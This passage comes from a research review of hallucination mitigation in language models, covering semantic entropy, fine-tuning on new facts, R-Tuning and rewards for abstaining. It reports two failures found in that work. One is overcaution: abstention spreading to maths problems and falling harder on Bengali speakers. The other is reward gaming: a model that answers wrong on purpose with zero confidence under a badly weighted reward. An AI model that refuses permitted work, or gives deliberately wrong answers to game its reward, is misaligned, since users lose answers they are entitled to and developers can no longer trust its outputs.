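The method can group answers incorrectly. When Llama 2 dated the launch of BSkyB's digital service to "1998" in some answers and "1 October 1998" in others, the method treated these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer. To check a long text, the method must first split it into claims and write questions that each claim would answer. When Farquhar and colleagues did this for GPT-4's biographies of 21 people, the method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

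### What disagreement misses

Farquhar and colleagues do not claim to detect errors that a model makes consistently, such as learned misconceptions. Agnimo and colleagues compared 46 ways of estimating uncertainty on three open models and found that other kinds of hallucination also go undetected. The table gives AUROC averaged over the models.

| What the method had to detect | Semantic entropy | Best of the 46 |
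|---|---|---|
| Wrong short answers from memory | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Treating an invented thing as real | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Long answers with too few supported facts | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Statements unfaithful to a document | 0.42 | 0.69 |

The best method differed from row to row, so no single method achieved all the results in the last column. For unfaithful statements, semantic entropy did worse than chance, while counting the tokens in the response scored 0.69, equal to the best estimator. Long responses fail this test more often because one hallucinated passage is enough to fail a response. For Llama 2 13B, the failure rate was 27% among the shortest fifth of responses and 85% among the longest fifth.

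These models have 7 to 13 billion parameters and are several generations old, so newer ones might give different results. The figure for long answers is also hard to interpret because an accurate answer could fail by containing too few facts. Still, the low score for documents agrees with Hajji and colleagues' finding that disagreement is a poor signal when a model has a passage to follow.

*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends semantic entropy as a safety check in hospitals, along with retrieval and having the model check its own facts. Semantic entropy may help when a doctor asks a model a factual question. But when a model summarises a patient's notes, the main danger is that it will say something the notes do not support, and semantic entropy was worst at detecting such statements.

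### Fine-tuning on new facts

Fine-tuning a model on facts it lacks can increase hallucination rather than reduce it. Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned a model on questions and answers, varying the share of examples that contained facts it did not already know (*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, 2024). The model learned these examples more slowly than the familiar ones, and as it learned them, its tendency to hallucinate about other things rose linearly.

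Later work offers explanations. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a finding by Kang and others that a fine-tuned model answers unfamiliar questions by imitating the responses it saw for unfamiliar examples in training. If those responses were all confident, the model learns to answer confidently. Sun and others found that newly learned answers also become more probable in unrelated contexts. Most of these experiments used short questions without documents and mixed several kinds of knowledge together, so they are weaker evidence about other tasks. Qwen's hallucination score also rose after Chen and Arditi trained it on 1,000 recent events, a further sign that the effect is real.

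Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on correct answers and tested it without retrieval. On average, the share of wrong answers rose from 53.1% to 75.2%, and the share of right answers fell from 32.1% to 24.8%. The model abstained on about 15% of questions before this training and on none afterwards, which accounts for about two-thirds of the additional errors.

### Fine-tuning on "I don't know"

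Kang's explanation suggests changing the answers to the unfamiliar examples. A method called R-Tuning does this, and Wei and colleagues used the following version of it:

1. Have the model answer each training question 256 times.
2. If none of the answers is right, replace the reference answer with "I don't know".
3. Fine-tune the model on the revised set.

Without retrieval, R-Tuning lowered Llama's wrong answers from 53.1% to 33.5%, but right answers also fell, from 32.1% to 19.9%. Some of the lost answers were to questions the model could have answered. The training also affected mathematics, which it was not meant to do. Before R-Tuning, the model solved 83.0% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Afterwards, it abstained on 91.3% and solved only 2.4%.

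One reason may be that the labels are fixed before training starts, while the model keeps changing. The labels also teach the model a phrase without showing it the penalty for a wrong answer.

### Rewarding abstention

Reinforcement learning can include that cost, because it scores the answers the model gives during training. Wei and colleagues gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The training method samples a group of responses to each question and compares each reward r with the rest of the group:

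advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and responses with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a group has one abstention and one wrong answer. The rewards are 0 and −1, so the advantages are +1 and −1, and the model learns to abstain. If the group has one abstention and one right answer, the rewards are 0 and 1, and the model learns to answer. If the reward were 1 for a right answer and −1 for everything else, both responses in the first group would get −1 and the model would learn nothing from them, while the second group would still discourage abstention.

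The table shows the average results for Llama 3.1 8B with retrieval.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Two rewards | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Three rewards | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

Training with three rewards instead of two led to about 29 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions, but also about 8 fewer right ones. The three-reward model also seemed to abstain on suitable questions. On a set of difficult questions that almost no method answered correctly, it abstained 84.5% of the time, while the two-reward model was wrong on nearly all of them. On the mathematics problems, the three-reward model abstained on only 2.7% and solved 84.6%.

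In some runs of this training, described in *KARL* (2026), the model abstained too much early on and never recovered. If every response in a group is an abstention, all the rewards are the same, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) explains this collapse theoretically. It favours a different reward, similar to one that Damani and others proposed in 2025, in which the model always answers and states its confidence.

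Such a reward can take the form

reward = a × y − b × (q − y)²

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, q is the stated confidence, and a and b are weights. The squared term, called the Brier score, makes honesty the best policy. If a model has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% costs it 0.24 on average, and stating 100% costs it 0.40.

The weight on correctness, a, must be larger than the weight on the calibration penalty, b. Suppose a is 1, b is 2 and the model has a 30% chance of being right. An honest attempt earns 0.3 − 2 × 0.21 = −0.12 on average, but a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. Training could then produce a model like the one Kalai and colleagues describe, which is perfectly calibrated and always wrong.

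It is probably hardest to teach models to abstain when they are asked about real but obscure things. In a separate test of 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues found that models were more likely to abstain when asked about invented artworks and papers than about real ones that few people know. They suggest that a real but obscure painting leaves enough of a trace in the training data to encourage a guess. A half-familiar name such as Karpathy's has a similar effect. Reasoning made GPT-5.2 abstain more on such questions, but tended to make DeepSeek abstain less.

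### Choosing a threshold

Any of these methods can produce fewer errors if the developer accepts more refusals. Wei and colleagues trained Llama with three different rewards for abstaining and tested it on one set of questions with retrieval. The last two columns show the average score per hundred questions when a wrong answer loses 1 point or 3 points.

| Reward for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 |
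|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 | 3.1 |

Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 removed 7.5 errors per hundred questions and lost only 1.1 right answers. Raising it to 0.5 removed 3.6 more errors but lost another 6.1 right answers. Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 gives the best balance, which is true if one error cancels out one right answer. If an error cancels out three, the most cautious model is best. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that the size of this reward directly controls the trade-off, and that moderate rewards reduce larger models' accuracy only slightly.

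A developer who trains one model for everyone therefore has to guess how serious a wrong answer will be for its users. *TIAR* (2026) describes a method by Wu and others in which the user instead sets a risk score t between 0 and 1, and the training reward for abstaining is 2t − 1. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns −1, the model does best by answering only when its probability of being right is above t, as it would under an open rubric.

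Most users will not want to choose a confidence threshold. The operator of a service, such as a hospital or a quiz app, is often better placed to set a default because the operator knows what the answers are for. If the model gives a confidence level with each answer, the operator can change the threshold without retraining the model. But this works only if the confidence levels are calibrated for the questions people ask, and they tend to be too high.

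Refusals also affect some users more than others. The Llama model that named most capitals correctly in English got most of them wrong in Bengali. A perfect threshold for refusing would prevent many false answers in Bengali, but the model would then refuse Bengali speakers far more often than English speakers. Better retrieval or training data would help them, and anyone with an obscure question, more than a more cautious model would.

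### Delay and expense

Semantic entropy requires generating ten answers instead of one and comparing them. Longer reasoning also takes more time and does not always help. On Fan and colleagues' legal questions, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46.4% without reasoning, 28.8% with low effort, 33.5% with medium effort and 25.7% with high effort. Opus 4.5 stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every level. Checking by hand is slower still. Fan and colleagues' two annotators needed around ten hours to extract and check the claims in ten responses.

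*Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Gumaan, 2025) proposes a workflow that searches only when a detector flags the first answer. This would save money when most answers are reliable, but a detector that only measures disagreement between answers would not trigger a search when the model repeats the same error.

### When invention is wanted

All of these methods rely on the assumption that the user wants facts. If ten samples of a story about a lighthouse keeper give her ten different names, the semantic entropy of her name is 2.30, the highest possible for ten answers, even though none of the names is an error. A model trained to say "I don't know" might decline to name her. The results above do not include a test on fiction, but R-Tuning's effect on mathematics shows that training a model to abstain can make it abstain on tasks where doing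 so is useless.

Gumaan accepts additions in creative writing if they are consistent with general knowledge and introduce no false facts. That rule is too strict for most fiction, because invented characters are themselves false facts. A better rule would depend on what the writer presents as real. For example, a historical novelist may want an invented keeper in a lighthouse that actually stood in Dover in 1911, so a chatbot should make up the keeper freely but check the facts about the lighthouse. Role-play needs a similar distinction between details the user wants the model to invent and facts that should come from the character's record.
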